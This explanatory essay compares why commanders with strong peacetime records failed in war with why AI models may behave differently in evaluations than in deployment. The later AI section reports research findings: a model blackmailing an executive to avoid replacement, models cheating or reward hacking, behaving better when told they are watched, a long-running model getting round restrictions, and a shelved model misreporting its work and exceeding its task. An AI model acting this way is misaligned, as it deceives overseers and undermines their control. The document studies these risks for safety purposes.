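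Carlson blames personal connections for some of the worst American appointments of the Second World War, while Voth and Xu find that connections improved appointments on average. The findings differ partly because Carlson studied only failures, while Voth and Xu counted successes as well. The patrons also had different information. An admiral in Voth and Xu's study could often see how a relative had behaved in action, but Fredendall's patrons had no such evidence about him.

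The captains study also gives only limited support to Grant's argument that McClellan started too high. Ferrara and colleagues scored each captain's service in six-week periods. Most captains improved quickly in the first three or four months and then levelled off. The total gain over an average captain's service was only about 4 per cent of a standard deviation, far smaller than the differences between captains. Those captains were learning to lead a single company, though, and Grant was thinking of a man who moved from smaller commands to larger ones.

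Captains who took command in 1861 were an exception. They started with the lowest scores of any year, improved briefly and then got worse. The researchers suggest that these captains' men had elected them before anyone had seen them in battle, and began to desert once they had.

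## Explanations for failure after a good peacetime record

An officer who did well in peacetime can fail in war for several reasons. Writers on failed generals often settle on one without checking the others, although each would leave different evidence.

| Explanation | Example | What one would expect to find if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Peacetime never tested the decisive quality | Ernest Dawley was earnest and well informed, but lost his composure at Salerno | Officers with equally good records turn out very differently, and harsher training shows which is which |
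| Peacetime rewarded habits that did harm in war | American submarine captains learned in exercises that staying hidden mattered more than hitting the target | The best-rated officers do worse in war than the others |
| The officer managed his superiors' impressions | Lloyd Fredendall headed his dispatches "In the field" while living in a hotel | Before the war, his equals and subordinates thought less of him than his superiors did |
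| The command was larger than any he had held | Ambrose Burnside succeeded with 12,000 men and failed with 120,000 | He does well again when he returns to a smaller command |
| He had bad luck or a bad plan, and people judged him in hindsight | Edwin Harding attacked at Buna, New Guinea, in 1942 with hungry, half-trained troops | Other commanders fail in the same conditions, and he succeeds in better ones |

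Several of these explanations can apply to the same commander. At Fredericksburg, Burnside's command was too large for him, and he was also unlucky that his pontoons arrived late.

### Telling the explanations apart

Untested weaknesses and harmful habits need different remedies, and the Naval Submarine League analysis of wartime captains has an example of each. It describes a type of captain who was charming, articulate and an outstanding administrator, but too "high strung" for war. It attributes the failure to detect this weakness to the low budgets of the 1930s, which kept submarines from operating often enough to expose it. The harmful habit was caution. Mike Sellers recalled that a good wartime captain would usually act on a 60 per cent chance of success, which was unheard of in peacetime. More time at sea would probably have exposed the nervous captain, but it would not have made the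 cautious one bolder unless the Navy also stopped punishing captains for risks that went wrong.

The same author found signs that officers told their superiors what they wanted to hear. He read the pre-war correspondence about the HOR, a diesel engine that rarely ran for five hours without an oil line failing. The letters praised its compact design and hardly criticised it. He concluded that most submariners did not want to risk their promotion by complaining.

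Drake (2025), a colonel in the US Marine Corps, argues in *Military Bureaucracy and Decision-Making* that officers at every level normally act mainly to protect their status and reputation, whether or not they realise it. He admits that nobody has rigorously tested the theory. He is most convinced by how nearly every serviceman he explained it to agreed at once, but that mostly shows how common the complaint is. If all officers behave this way, the behaviour cannot by itself explain why only some of them fail. One would have to show that the officers who failed did it more, or had more to hide. That would require subordinates' opinions recorded before the war, and the US Army's efficiency reports were written only by superiors.

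The best evidence of whether a command was too large for an officer is how he performs in a smaller one. John Millikin lost his corps in 1945 and was given a division within a month. But by then he had more experience and faced a collapsing German army, so even a good performance would not prove that the corps had been too large for him.

Bad luck is hard to separate from bad command because two generals almost never face the same situation. Two generals at Buna came fairly close. As Morrison (1990) explains in *Important Differences Between Successful and Unsuccessful Senior Allied Army Combat Leaders*, Harding's division began its attack on 16 November 1942 and had not broken into the Japanese positions after two weeks. Douglas MacArthur sent Robert Eichelberger to relieve him. Eichelberger found starving men whose units had become badly mixed. He halted the fighting for two days, sorted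 out the units and gave the men their first hot meal in ten days. On 5 December he attacked and broke through to the sea, but he did not take all of Buna until 2 January.

The same soldiers did better under a new general, which counts against Harding. But by then they had also rested and eaten, and they still needed another month. One can blame Harding for not ordering that rest himself, but it is less clear that he would have failed with the rested, fed troops Eichelberger had on 5 December.

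### Dixon on the fear of failure

The best-known general theory comes from Norman Dixon's *On the Psychology of Military Incompetence* (1976). Dixon was a psychologist at University College London who had spent ten years as an officer in the Royal Engineers. He thought anxiety caused military incompetence, and that armies both attract anxious people and promote them. He rejected the popular idea that bad generals are stupid, because it doesn't explain how stupid men reach the top.

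Dixon distinguishes ambitious officers who hope to succeed and want to be good at their work from those who fear failure and want rank because it quiets their self-doubt. An army suits the second kind because it offers clear rules, visible rank and promotion for obedience. Maize, an online magazine, notes in a summary of Dixon's book that an army also tends to punish mistakes more than it rewards success. An officer who avoids mistakes can therefore rise a long way in peacetime. In high command he has to make risky decisions with poor information, and his anxiety makes this harder. Sandhurst's *On the Psychology of Military Incompetence* (2012), a review of the book for the British Army's officer academy, adds that in Dixon's theory the fear of failure grows with rank.

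Dixon mainly contrasts Bernard Montgomery, who won at El Alamein in 1942, with Charles Townshend, who surrendered at Kut in Mesopotamia in 1916 and then lived in a comfortable villa while thousands of his captured men died. Both were vain, ambitious and popular with their troops, but Dixon argues that they behaved differently when ambition and duty conflicted. This is his answer to the objection that Montgomery was perhaps merely luckier in his battle. In Dixon's view, Townshend always put himself first. Montgomery, while still a junior major general at Dunkirk in 1940, told his commander-in-chief that the wrong man had been chosen to lead the last stage of the evacuation, and got the choice changed.

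This is a good way to look for a difference in motive, because it relies on what the men did to their own disadvantage rather than on whether they won. Dixon also claims, less convincingly, that Townshend's earlier conduct made it unlikely that anyone would have given him an army. Townshend had been a public hero since the siege of Chitral in 1895, and the British did trust him with a division and an advance towards Baghdad.

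The theory is also hard to refute because it can explain opposite kinds of behaviour. Dixon cites psychological research suggesting that people who fear failure avoid tasks that might expose their weaknesses, but that if they cannot escape, they may pursue a nearly impossible goal with apparent determination. Fear of failure could therefore explain both McClellan's waiting and Burnside's repeated assaults. The research does offer one more specific prediction, that such people give up quickly when something they thought was easy goes wrong.

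Another test would compare promotion systems. A U.S. Naval Institute article (1927) warned that competition for promotion would bring out fear and self-interest, which promotion by seniority had restrained. If that is right, armies that promote by seniority should produce fewer anxious generals than armies that promote on superiors' opinions. Promotion by seniority can't favour timid officers over bold ones unless the bold ones leave or lose their posts.

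A Sandhurst review finds much of Dixon's book still useful but warns that it relies heavily on the late-Victorian and Edwardian army. It also questions the emphasis Dixon places on toilet training and cold parents in arguing that adult anxiety starts in early childhood. His observations about how armies reward caution do not depend on that theory.

### Failures without matching successes

The most serious objection to Dixon is that he started with disasters. He says in his preface that the vast majority of senior commanders succeed in war, and he calls his accounts of battles "deliberately selective" because he wanted a faint pattern to stand out. But if he left out cases that did not fit, his selection may have created the pattern.

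To judge whether a trait contributed to generals' failures, a researcher needs to know how common it was among successful generals. If eight out of ten generals in both groups feared failure, for example, that fear would not be strong evidence of why some failed. Dixon compares his method to studying metal fatigue in aircraft accidents, which does not require an investigator to discuss other causes such as bad weather or drunken pilots. However, an engineer can also inspect aircraft that landed safely to see whether they have the same fatigue.

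Dixon discusses successful commanders, including Wellington, Nelson and Slim, and finds in them the traits that psychologists associate with hope of success. One is a preference for working with capable strangers over less capable friends. Another is a willingness to take part in psychological experiments. Wellington was never the subject of such experiments, so Dixon has to treat this trait as a sign of general self-confidence. These men are famous because they won, so they are not a matched comparison group for those who failed. A fair comparison would take officers with similar ranks, records and commands, and ask someone who did not know the results to judge how much each man feared failure.

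His theory also fits some disasters better than others. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing On the Psychology of Military Incompetence* opens with one of his cases, General William Elphinstone, whose army perished on the retreat from Kabul in 1842. Elphinstone was well connected and had fought at Waterloo, but by 1842 that battle was more than twenty-six years past and he was crippled by gout. His age and illness might explain the disaster without any theory of personality.

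### Janowitz on managers and heroic leaders

In *The Professional Soldier* (1960), a study of the American officer corps, the sociologist Morris Janowitz described three types of officer: the heroic leader, who embodies the traditional fighting spirit; the military manager, who organises people and resources; and the military technologist. An essay by the Australian Army Research Centre calls these ideal types, meaning simplified patterns that few real officers fit exactly.

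Janowitz thought that managers had become more important as armies grew larger and more technical. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military Mission* describes some of the pressures behind this. Once the main task was to deter war rather than fight it, military leaders had to deal with political, social and economic policy, and their work became more like that of civilians.

Applied to failed commanders, this suggests that peacetime gives managers more chances to stand out, while war also demands heroic leadership. McClellan fits this description well, but Eisenhower was largely a manager and succeeded. According to *A Book Review About Leadership* (Harihareswara, 2009), Dixon thought that a senior commander often has to be a heroic leader, manager, technocrat, politician and father figure at once. An army could therefore promote excellent managers and still be short of people who could fill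 all these roles.

Janowitz also argued that officers could reach high rank by doing well in a standard career, but that the few at the very top, who needed new ideas and political skill, more often had unconventional careers. If so, the usual peacetime record should predict performance better in the more routine senior posts than in the top ones.

### Rosen on promotion and innovation

Janowitz describes which officers an organisation tends to produce, and the political scientist Stephen Rosen asks how it can produce different ones before a war starts. In *Winning the Next War* (1991), he argues that an armed service changes in peacetime when respected senior officers form a new idea of how the next war will be fought and create a path to promotion for younger officers who practise the new methods. Defeats, orders from politicians and brilliant outsiders rarely cause such change. The process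 is slow because the younger officers need many years to reach senior command.

One of his main examples is American naval aviation. Rear Admiral William Moffett, who headed the Navy's Bureau of Aeronautics from 1921, worked to make flying a career that could lead to high command. From 1926 the law required the captain of an aircraft carrier to be qualified in aviation, so ambitious officers had a reason to qualify. In the same years, the Navy taught submarine captains that a visible periscope could end their careers.

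This comparison suggests that the usefulness of peacetime records depends on what senior officers choose to reward, and so partly on how well those officers guess what the next war will be like. Moffett guessed well. A navy that based its promotions on an equally bold but mistaken idea would have filled its senior posts with specialists in the wrong thing. Rosen's argument concerns whole services, so it cannot explain why one submarine captain attacked and another with the same training did not.

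### Judging after the result

Some commanders look like failures only because of where accounts of their careers end. Morrison compares two successful Allied generals, Eichelberger and William Slim, with two unsuccessful ones, Claude Auchinleck and Arthur Percival. He concludes that the successful pair had a balance of qualities such as determination and presence of mind, while the others lacked that balance or had some fatal flaw. His comparison is a small improvement on studying failures alone, but he knew which generals had succeeded before he looked for the qualities.

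Slim's record shows how hindsight can affect judgments of a commander's character. In 1940 he captured Gallabat, in the Sudan, but failed to take nearby Metemma and had to withdraw. In March 1942 he took over a corps in Burma, and within about two months the Japanese had driven it out of the country in a retreat of 1,000 miles. A list of failed generals drawn up that May could have included him. He later commanded the army that reconquered Burma, so Morrison can treat his calm during the retreat as an early sign of greatness. Morrison may be right, but if Slim had never held another command, a historian might have described the same calm as a failure to grasp how bad things were.

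Slim also took a big risk in Syria in 1941. A dust storm had spoiled his first attempt to get round the town of Deir-ez-Zor, so he drained his supply vehicles to fuel a second attempt, against the advice of the officer who would lead it. The attack surprised the defenders and captured the town. If another storm had stranded much of his force, the same decision would now look reckless.

Explanations that blame the organisation instead of the general are also open to dispute. In *Military Misfortunes* (1990), Eliot Cohen and John Gooch trace defeats to organisations that failed to learn, anticipate or adapt. The historian Robert Doughty, in a review essay also titled *Military Misfortunes*, objects that their method begins by deciding what the crucial failure was, and that people who disagree about this will explain the defeat differently. Cohen and Gooch attribute the 1st Marine Division's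 better performance than Army units in Korea in 1950 to its emphasis on basic skills. Doughty points out that the division was also fresh, nearly at full strength and within easy reach of supply ships, while the Army units had been through months of heavy fighting.

The best protection against hindsight is a judgement written down before the result was known. McNair's gradings of 1941 and Patton's 1944 ranking of corps commanders are valuable for this reason, even where they were wrong.

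### How many failures a useful record would allow

Even without hindsight or bad luck in the choice of cases, an army should expect many of the commanders it promotes in peacetime to disappoint in war. If it has 1,000 candidates and gives commands to the 100 with the best peacetime ratings, some of the 100 will probably do worse in war than the average candidate would have done.

The answer depends on the correlation between ratings and wartime performance. A correlation of 0 means the rating gives no information about performance, and 1 means it predicts performance perfectly. The figures below apply if ratings and performance both follow a bell curve.

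| Correlation | Average performance of the 100 chosen, in standard deviations above the average candidate | Number of the 100 who do worse than the average candidate | Number of the 100 best wartime commanders who get a command |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 0.53 | 29 | 22 |
| 0.6 | 1.05 | 10 | 39 |

If the correlation between peacetime ratings and wartime performance were 0, choosing commanders by rating would be the same as choosing them at random, and about half of those chosen would be below average in war.

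The calculation for the other rows starts with the ratings of the 100. Officers in the top tenth have ratings at least 1.28 standard deviations above average, and those chosen average about 1.75 above. Only part of this advantage carries over to war. If the correlation between ratings and wartime performance is 0.3, their expected wartime performance is 0.3 × 1.75, or about 0.53 standard deviations above average.

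Individual officers will do better or worse than their ratings predict. At a correlation of 0.3, their results still vary around the prediction with a standard deviation of 0.95, almost as much as if nobody had used the ratings. A typical chosen officer is expected to perform 0.53 above average, so if results follow a bell curve, he has about a 29 per cent chance of ending up below average.

At a correlation of 0.6, the typical chosen officer's expected wartime performance is above average by a larger margin, 1.05 standard deviations, and the spread around it is only 0.8. His chance of performing below average is about 9 per cent. The chance across all the chosen officers is about 10 per cent, because those who only just made the cut run a greater risk.

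A correlation of 0.3 between peacetime records and wartime performance would be useful to an army. Of 100 commanders chosen for their excellent records, 71 would be above average in war, instead of the 50 expected by chance, and more than twice as many would be among the very best. The other 29 would be below average. A list of peacetime generals who failed in war therefore cannot show that peacetime records are worthless, because some commanders would fail even if the records were useful.

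Rapid expansion leads to more failures because the army can't be as selective. If the correlation between peacetime ratings and wartime performance is 0.3, taking the top half of candidates instead of the top tenth raises the share who turn out below average from 29 to 40 per cent, even though the ratings are just as accurate as before. An army whose ratings are as inflated as the US Army's were may not even be able to identify the top tenth.

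Below average does not mean disastrous, so one cannot compare these figures directly with the relief rates of submarine captains or French generals.

### Officers who never got a command

In the example, 900 officers never command in war. With a correlation of 0.3, they include 78 of the 100 who would have been the best wartime commanders. Nobody can identify those 78, because they have no wartime results.

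Washingtonian's *Where Have All the Warriors Gone* (2015) describes Robert Dilger as a much-decorated American fighter pilot in Vietnam who later designed more realistic training and a cannon shell that saved the Pentagon a billion dollars. The Air Force eased him out after 24 years without making him a general. He might have been an excellent one, or he might have been unable to run a large organisation despite his skill as a pilot and inventor.

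These missing results distort comparisons among the officers who did get commands. The 100 chosen all have high ratings, so their ratings vary too little to compare usefully with their performance. If the correlation between rating and performance is 0.6 among all 1,000 candidates, it falls to about 0.29 among the 100. If it is 0.3, it falls to about 0.13, which is hard to tell from zero with only 100 people. This weakens the evidence that class rank at Leavenworth was a poor guide to performance among 34 American corps commanders. The Army had already selected those men several times, and class rank might have predicted more among all the officers it could have chosen.

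Armies rarely appoint commanders with poor records at random, which creates a different problem in judging whether records predict performance. Raymond McLain, for example, had little schooling, but he had already been in battle when Bradley gave him a division. If men with weak records get commands only when someone has seen them do something impressive, they may perform as well as men with strong records. Records will then look useless, even if they would have been a good guide to how other officers would perform.

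The opposite bias is also possible. An army may give its best-rated officers the best-trained divisions or the easiest tasks, and their success will then make the ratings look more accurate than they are.

Promotion by seniority allows a limited comparison of how well-rated and poorly rated officers perform in war, because it gives commands to some officers whom their superiors rate poorly. Sudden deaths in battle also help, because they put deputies in command whom nobody had chosen for the job. Voth and Xu's study adds the fighting records of naval officers whose own relatives had passed them over.

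## AI systems: conduct in tests and conduct in use

Researchers can run controlled experiments on AI systems that no army could run on its commanders. Most of the evidence concerns language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to answer questions and write. A model can also work as an agent when developers connect it to other software, so that it runs programs, edits files and looks things up online with little supervision.

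Developers evaluate a model before release, partly to find out whether it will mislead users or go beyond its instructions. Critics argue that a model may behave well in these evaluations and worse in deployment, where the stakes are real and some situations are new. The tests may have left something out, just as peacetime service did not test Ernest Dawley's composure, or the model may have behaved differently because it recognised the tests.

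### Telling a test from real use

For *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 413 transcripts of models in evaluations and 333 of models in real use. They showed these to 12 models and asked in several ways whether each transcript came from a test. They scored the answers on a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means that a model rated every test as more test-like than every real conversation. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older models.

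These scores show what a model can do when asked. Li and colleagues deliberately did not measure whether it considers the question unprompted or acts on the answer. They also found that every model they checked rated conversations written by one of Anthropic's models as more like real use, so part of such a score can reflect writing style.

Ordinary evaluations are often very easy for a model to spot. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 classify transcripts of its own work. It labelled at least 98.9 per cent of the transcripts from every kind of evaluation as tests, but only 5.38 per cent of real conversations. The clues were mostly obvious, such as exam-style questions, much as umpires' white flags showed officers that they were on manoeuvres.

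Constantin (2026) reports in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* that Chinese models, including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, can also recognise safety tests.

Researchers who only read what a model writes may miss this recognition. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) examined the internal activity of six models. In each one they found a pattern that separated test questions from real users' questions much better than chance. Yet at least 93.9 per cent of each model's answers to test questions gave no sign that the model recognised a test. The test questions also differed from the real ones in topic and style, so the pattern may partly reflect those differences.

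Models can become better at spotting tests without being trained to. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems, worked with OpenAI on *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025). In one experimental training run, the share of cases in which the model said it was being tested rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent. Heidari and colleagues note that the researchers saw a large increase after training aimed only at making a model more capable. Li and colleagues cite a similar rise, from 20 to 80 per cent, during the training of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

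### Whether recognition changes conduct

The best-known comparison comes from Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), in which models at a fictional company could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1 per cent of runs where it said it believed the scenario was real, and in 6.5 per cent of runs where it said it believed it was being tested.

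This is only a correlation, because the researchers sorted the runs afterwards by what the model had written instead of assigning the belief in advance. Something else could have caused both the remark and the restraint. For example, the model may have reasoned at greater length in some runs, which would make it more likely both to notice that the story was contrived and to think of an alternative to blackmail. Comparing officers who called a manoeuvre unrealistic with officers who did not would have the same flaw. To show that the belief changes conduct, researchers have to vary the belief and hold everything else constant.

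One way to compare a model's conduct in tests and in use is to tell it that it is in a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a task that offered Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 an easy way to cheat. The model cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in 7 per cent when an added sentence said that the task belonged to a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same sentence only reduced cheating from 57 to 53 per cent. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. It covers a single task, and the added sentence may work partly as a hint to behave well.

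Manodeep Ray, Vivek Srivastava and their colleagues ran a larger experiment of this type, which Fadelli describes in *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched*. They gave ten models everyday dilemmas and a rule that required setting aside some value, such as sympathy. In one condition they told the models that their answers might be monitored, and in the other that they would not be. Averaged over 32 values, the rate of following the rule differed between the two conditions by about 5 to 50 percentage points, depending on the model. The models with large gaps often gave possible retraining as a reason for obeying when monitored. But the models were choosing between two written options, and several of them were small or old by 2026 standards.

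*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes how Anthropic researchers suppressed features of Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity that they associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned being in a test less often and misbehaved more. This is stronger evidence than the blackmail comparison because the researchers made the change themselves. However, the same features might make a model wary of suspicious requests from real users, so suppressing them may do more than remove the belief that it is in a test.

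Other experiments found effects of different sizes. In their review of this research, Heidari and colleagues describe one group that inserted statements about being tested into the reasoning of several open models and found little change in the models' behaviour. Another group found that such statements made Kimi K2.5 refuse more harmful requests. The Apollo and OpenAI researchers found that reasoning about being tested reduced covert actions, in which a model breaks rules and hides it. Part of the improvement they saw after training models to avoid covert actions may therefore have come from the models recognising the tests.

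These results need not contradict one another, since the experiments used different models and measures. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compares six ways of measuring evaluation awareness in open models and finds that their results are barely correlated. A model that is good at labelling transcripts may not be the one whose conduct changes most. There is probably no single figure for how much evaluation awareness inflates test results.

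### Models that did worse in the test

In November 2026 Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen published a study comparing how six AI models behaved in a safety test called "Respecting Warnings" and in similar real situations. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that the real situations came from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, and that all six models did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. People usually worry about the opposite, that a model will behave better when it recognises a test.

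The models' responses described the situation as a test in 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of the test cases and 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of the real ones. According to the researchers, a model's interpretation of what the test was about mattered most.

| What the model guessed the test was measuring | Success in respecting the warning |
|---|---|
| Whether it respects warnings (correct) | 61.3% |
| Whether it resists malicious instructions planted in its material | 22.8% |
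| All attempts together | 46.1% |

A model that mistakes a real warning for a planted trick will presumably ignore it and think this is the safe choice. The researchers matched tests to real cases only approximately. They also sorted the attempts by what the models wrote, so the table has the same weakness as the blackmail comparison.

*Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* reports a similar pattern in an open model, Qwen3-32B. The model complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning treated them as a test of its ability to follow instructions than when it treated them as a test of its limits. Recognition of a test can therefore make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is.

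### A model that OpenAI paused and one that it shelved

Some failures appear only in use because nobody thought to test for them. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work on one problem for very long periods. The company gave a limited number of its own staff access, monitored what the model did, and soon saw failures that its evaluations had missed. Earlier models had usually stopped when they met a restriction on what they could reach, but this one often looked for a way around it and sometimes found one. In some cases it did something nobody would have approved through a series of steps that each looked acceptable.

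OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations from the incidents. It had noticed that its models retained instructions less well during long sessions, so it trained this one to retain them better. It added a monitor that reviews the whole course of a session and can stop it. OpenAI then replayed a few of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and OpenAI judged the cases they missed to be minor. It restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious attempt to get round the safeguards.

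This is OpenAI's account of how it handled its own problem, and it gives no rates of misbehavior before or after. It is still good evidence that the tests were incomplete, because OpenAI had little reason to invent failures that the tests had missed. Evaluations written for short tasks could hardly show what a model would do after many hours.

In a November 2026 paper, Anthropic argued that one-question tests may not show how a model behaves in real situations, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. A model may refuse a harmful request at first and then comply after the user rephrases it several times.

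Developers sometimes hold back a model because of how it behaves in tests. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after the model showed more deceptive behaviour in internal tests than its predecessor (Rai 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In some tests it did not accurately report what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on either point.

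NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* adds that the same model was also less prone to "model laziness", which includes giving up when a task becomes hard. OpenAI had also seen persistence and overstepping together in its long-running model. The persistence that helps a model finish a difficult task is dangerous when the obstacle is a rule. Similarly, Lloyd Fredendall's severity impressed Lesley McNair in a training camp but did harm in Tunisia.

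The Astra case shows that evaluations can find misconduct even though models often recognise them. How accurate these evaluations were is unknown, because OpenAI did not release the model and nobody can compare its test results with its conduct among the public. Likewise, nobody knows how the officers whom McNair rejected would have fought. Given the study by Hsu and Arnesen, such a model might have behaved somewhat better in use than in the tests, but OpenAI could not reasonably have relied on that.

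### Forecasting conduct from real conversations

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make evaluations resemble deployment as closely as possible. They took users' conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages, and had the new model write the next reply. Another model checked the replies for 20 kinds of misconduct, such as producing forbidden sexual content or deceiving the user about the use of a tool. The share of bad replies was the forecast for the new model. After release, they measured the same things in real conversations. The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

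They compared their forecasts with those from two simpler methods. One used difficult prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. The other used the previous model's rate of each kind of misconduct as the forecast.

| Comparison | Result of replaying conversations |
|---|---|
| Predicting whether a kind of forbidden content would become more or less common, where the rate changed at least 1.5-fold | Right 92% of the time, against 54% for difficult prompts |
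| Forecasting GPT-5.4's rates of forbidden content | Better than difficult prompts for 6 of 9 kinds |
| Forecasting all of GPT-5.4's rates | Better than assuming no change for 11 of 20 kinds |
| The same, where the rate changed at least 1.5-fold | Better for 8 of 11 kinds |
| The same, where the rate changed less | Better for 3 of 9 kinds |

Replaying conversations forecast misbehavior clearly better than using difficult prompts, which resemble the evaluations developers normally run. Overall, it was not better than assuming no change from the previous model, because GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often as its predecessor in many categories. The method is most useful where a new model behaves differently from the old one, which is also where a developer most needs a forecast.

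The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They traced most of their largest errors to differences between the software they used for the replay and the software real users had. Without those differences, they estimate that their worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging, but they calculated it afterwards and did not test it as a forecast.

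Replayed conversations also gave fewer clues that they were part of an evaluation. On three measures of evaluation awareness, the rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use. On one of these measures, ordinary tests of whether models behave as intended had produced more than 500 times the rate in real use.

Agents are harder to test this way, because their next step depends on files, websites and other programs that may have changed. Letting an unreleased model act on real systems could cause the damage the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model imitate those programs' replies, and gave it the original session, the files as they were at the time and examples of past replies. They had a third model try to distinguish real sessions from imitations. It mistook the imitation for the real session in 49.5 per cent of cases, about what guessing would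 produce. When the imitating model didn't have the extra material, the figure was 11.6 per cent.

### How far the comparison with commanders holds

The manoeuvres of 1941 and OpenAI's evaluations were both too short to show what happens late in a long effort, however carefully they were scored.

Easy early successes can mislead people about AI systems, as Fredendall's success at Oran misled Eisenhower about him. The restrictions on OpenAI's earlier models had worked partly because those models gave up when a restriction blocked them. That record did not show that the restrictions would contain a model that kept trying.

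Habits that suit a test can do harm outside it, as the American submarine captains' caution did. Training can shape a model more directly, because developers adjust the model itself according to its scores. Williams and colleagues class calculator hacking as reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing what the task was meant to require. Evidence also suggests that knowledge about tests can improve the results. Heidari and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained models on documents explaining how evaluations work. The models then scored as safer, though they never stated that they were in a test.

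The biggest difference is that developers can run a model through one situation thousands of times and learn how often it misbehaves, whereas a submarine captain's superiors had only a few patrols to judge him by. If the model does not misbehave in 10,000 independent runs, the true rate is very probably below 3 in 10,000, since a higher rate would produce no failures less than 5 per cent of the time. But a popular model may face the situation a million times in use, and even a rate just under that limit would then mean almost 300 failures. The calculation also assumes that the test matches real use, which repeating an artificial scenario cannot establish.

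A language model does not get frightened or tired, so much of what caused commanders to fail has no equivalent in it. Norman Dixon's theory of anxious generals cannot explain a model's failures, and neither can a lack of stamina like Joseph Callaghan's aboard *Porpoise*. A model can stop following its instructions during a long session, which looks a little like fatigue but has a different cause. Developers can measure this by running longer tests.

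A commander remained the same man, but a developer may replace a model within months, and the new model has no record in use. Its predecessor's record is often a good guide anyway. In the forecasts for GPT-5.4, assuming no change worked about as well overall as replaying conversations. The older record is a poor guide to whatever has changed, however. The one-sentence warning that hardly affected Fable 5.1 made a large difference to Fable 5.2, and nobody could have learned this from the older model's results.

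Every officer in Louisiana in 1941 knew that he was on manoeuvres, and his superiors could allow for it. With a model, evaluators may not know whether it has recognised the test or what it takes the test to be measuring. A model can also mistake real work for a test. The six models that Hsu and Arnesen studied said they were in a test in some of the real cases too. A general under fire at Kasserine knew that the fighting was real, but an agent that mistakes real work for a simulation may act as if nothing it does has consequences.

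The military cases are least informative about deliberate deception. They mostly show incapacity or trained caution, and there is no sign that Dawley, McClellan or the submarine captains had pretended to be a different kind of officer until they got their commands. The closest example is Fredendall's heading his dispatches "In the field", which was a minor vanity. These histories therefore support the concern that a test may miss the quality that matters most, but they give almost no support to the more alarming idea that a system might behave well for its evaluators so that it can behave differently later.

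Evidence for that idea has to come from AI systems themselves, and so far it is partial. Experiments show that some models follow rules more closely when the text indicates that people are watching, and that some mention retraining as a reason. They do not show a model keeping up good conduct for months to gain wider access. But a model that did so successfully would look the same in evaluations as one that was reliably well behaved.

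### Dangerous options and staged release

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks better evaluations cannot remove the main difficulty. He writes in *Giving AIs safe motivations* that "you can't safely and directly test whether you're doing it right." He has in mind future systems that could take control away from people if they chose to. Safety would then depend on the system rejecting that option every time it was available. Developers cannot safely test this with a real opportunity, because a single wrong choice might be irreversible. They can offer a fake opportunity, but the system may recognise it. They can also watch how the system handles smaller, safer temptations, but then they have to assume it would respond to a large one the same way.

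Carlsmith's argument applies even if the system is not deceptive. A system might sincerely follow its instructions in every safe situation and still act differently when it first had real power, because nothing in its training resembled that moment. He therefore separates two tasks. Developers need to make sure that a system is not merely acting well for its evaluators. They also need to learn how conduct in safe conditions generalises to dangerous ones, which they can study by testing how well conduct in one safe condition predicts conduct in another. The replayed conversations are an experiment of roughly this kind, although their purpose was more practical.

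In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, Carlsmith suggests that an AI system whose motives are strange by human standards might still behave safely in new conditions. He compares such systems to image recognition programs, which make mistakes no person would make but can be reliable enough for real work, even on pictures unlike those in their training. He is more optimistic about this than the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, but he still considers it extremely dangerous to rely on such systems to turn down power over people. An image recognition program is still useful if it mislabels a few pictures in a thousand, so the comparison is weak for Carlsmith's hardest case, which allows no failures at all.

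OpenAI's researchers put more trust in realistic tests combined with staged release. A developer replays real conversations to forecast common misconduct, then gives a few people access, watches closely, and pauses if something goes wrong. The developer turns each failure into a new test before giving more people access. OpenAI accepts that test conditions will never perfectly match real ones, so it tries to find the differences while they are still small. Ulysses Grant made a similar argument for starting a general with a smaller command.

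There is good evidence that this method can close much of the gap for ordinary misconduct. Most of the forecasts by Williams and colleagues fell within two to five times the real rate. Outsiders can use a less accurate version of the method. When the researchers replayed public conversations from 2023 and 2024 instead of OpenAI's recent ones, the average error was 2.44-fold instead of 1.75-fold.

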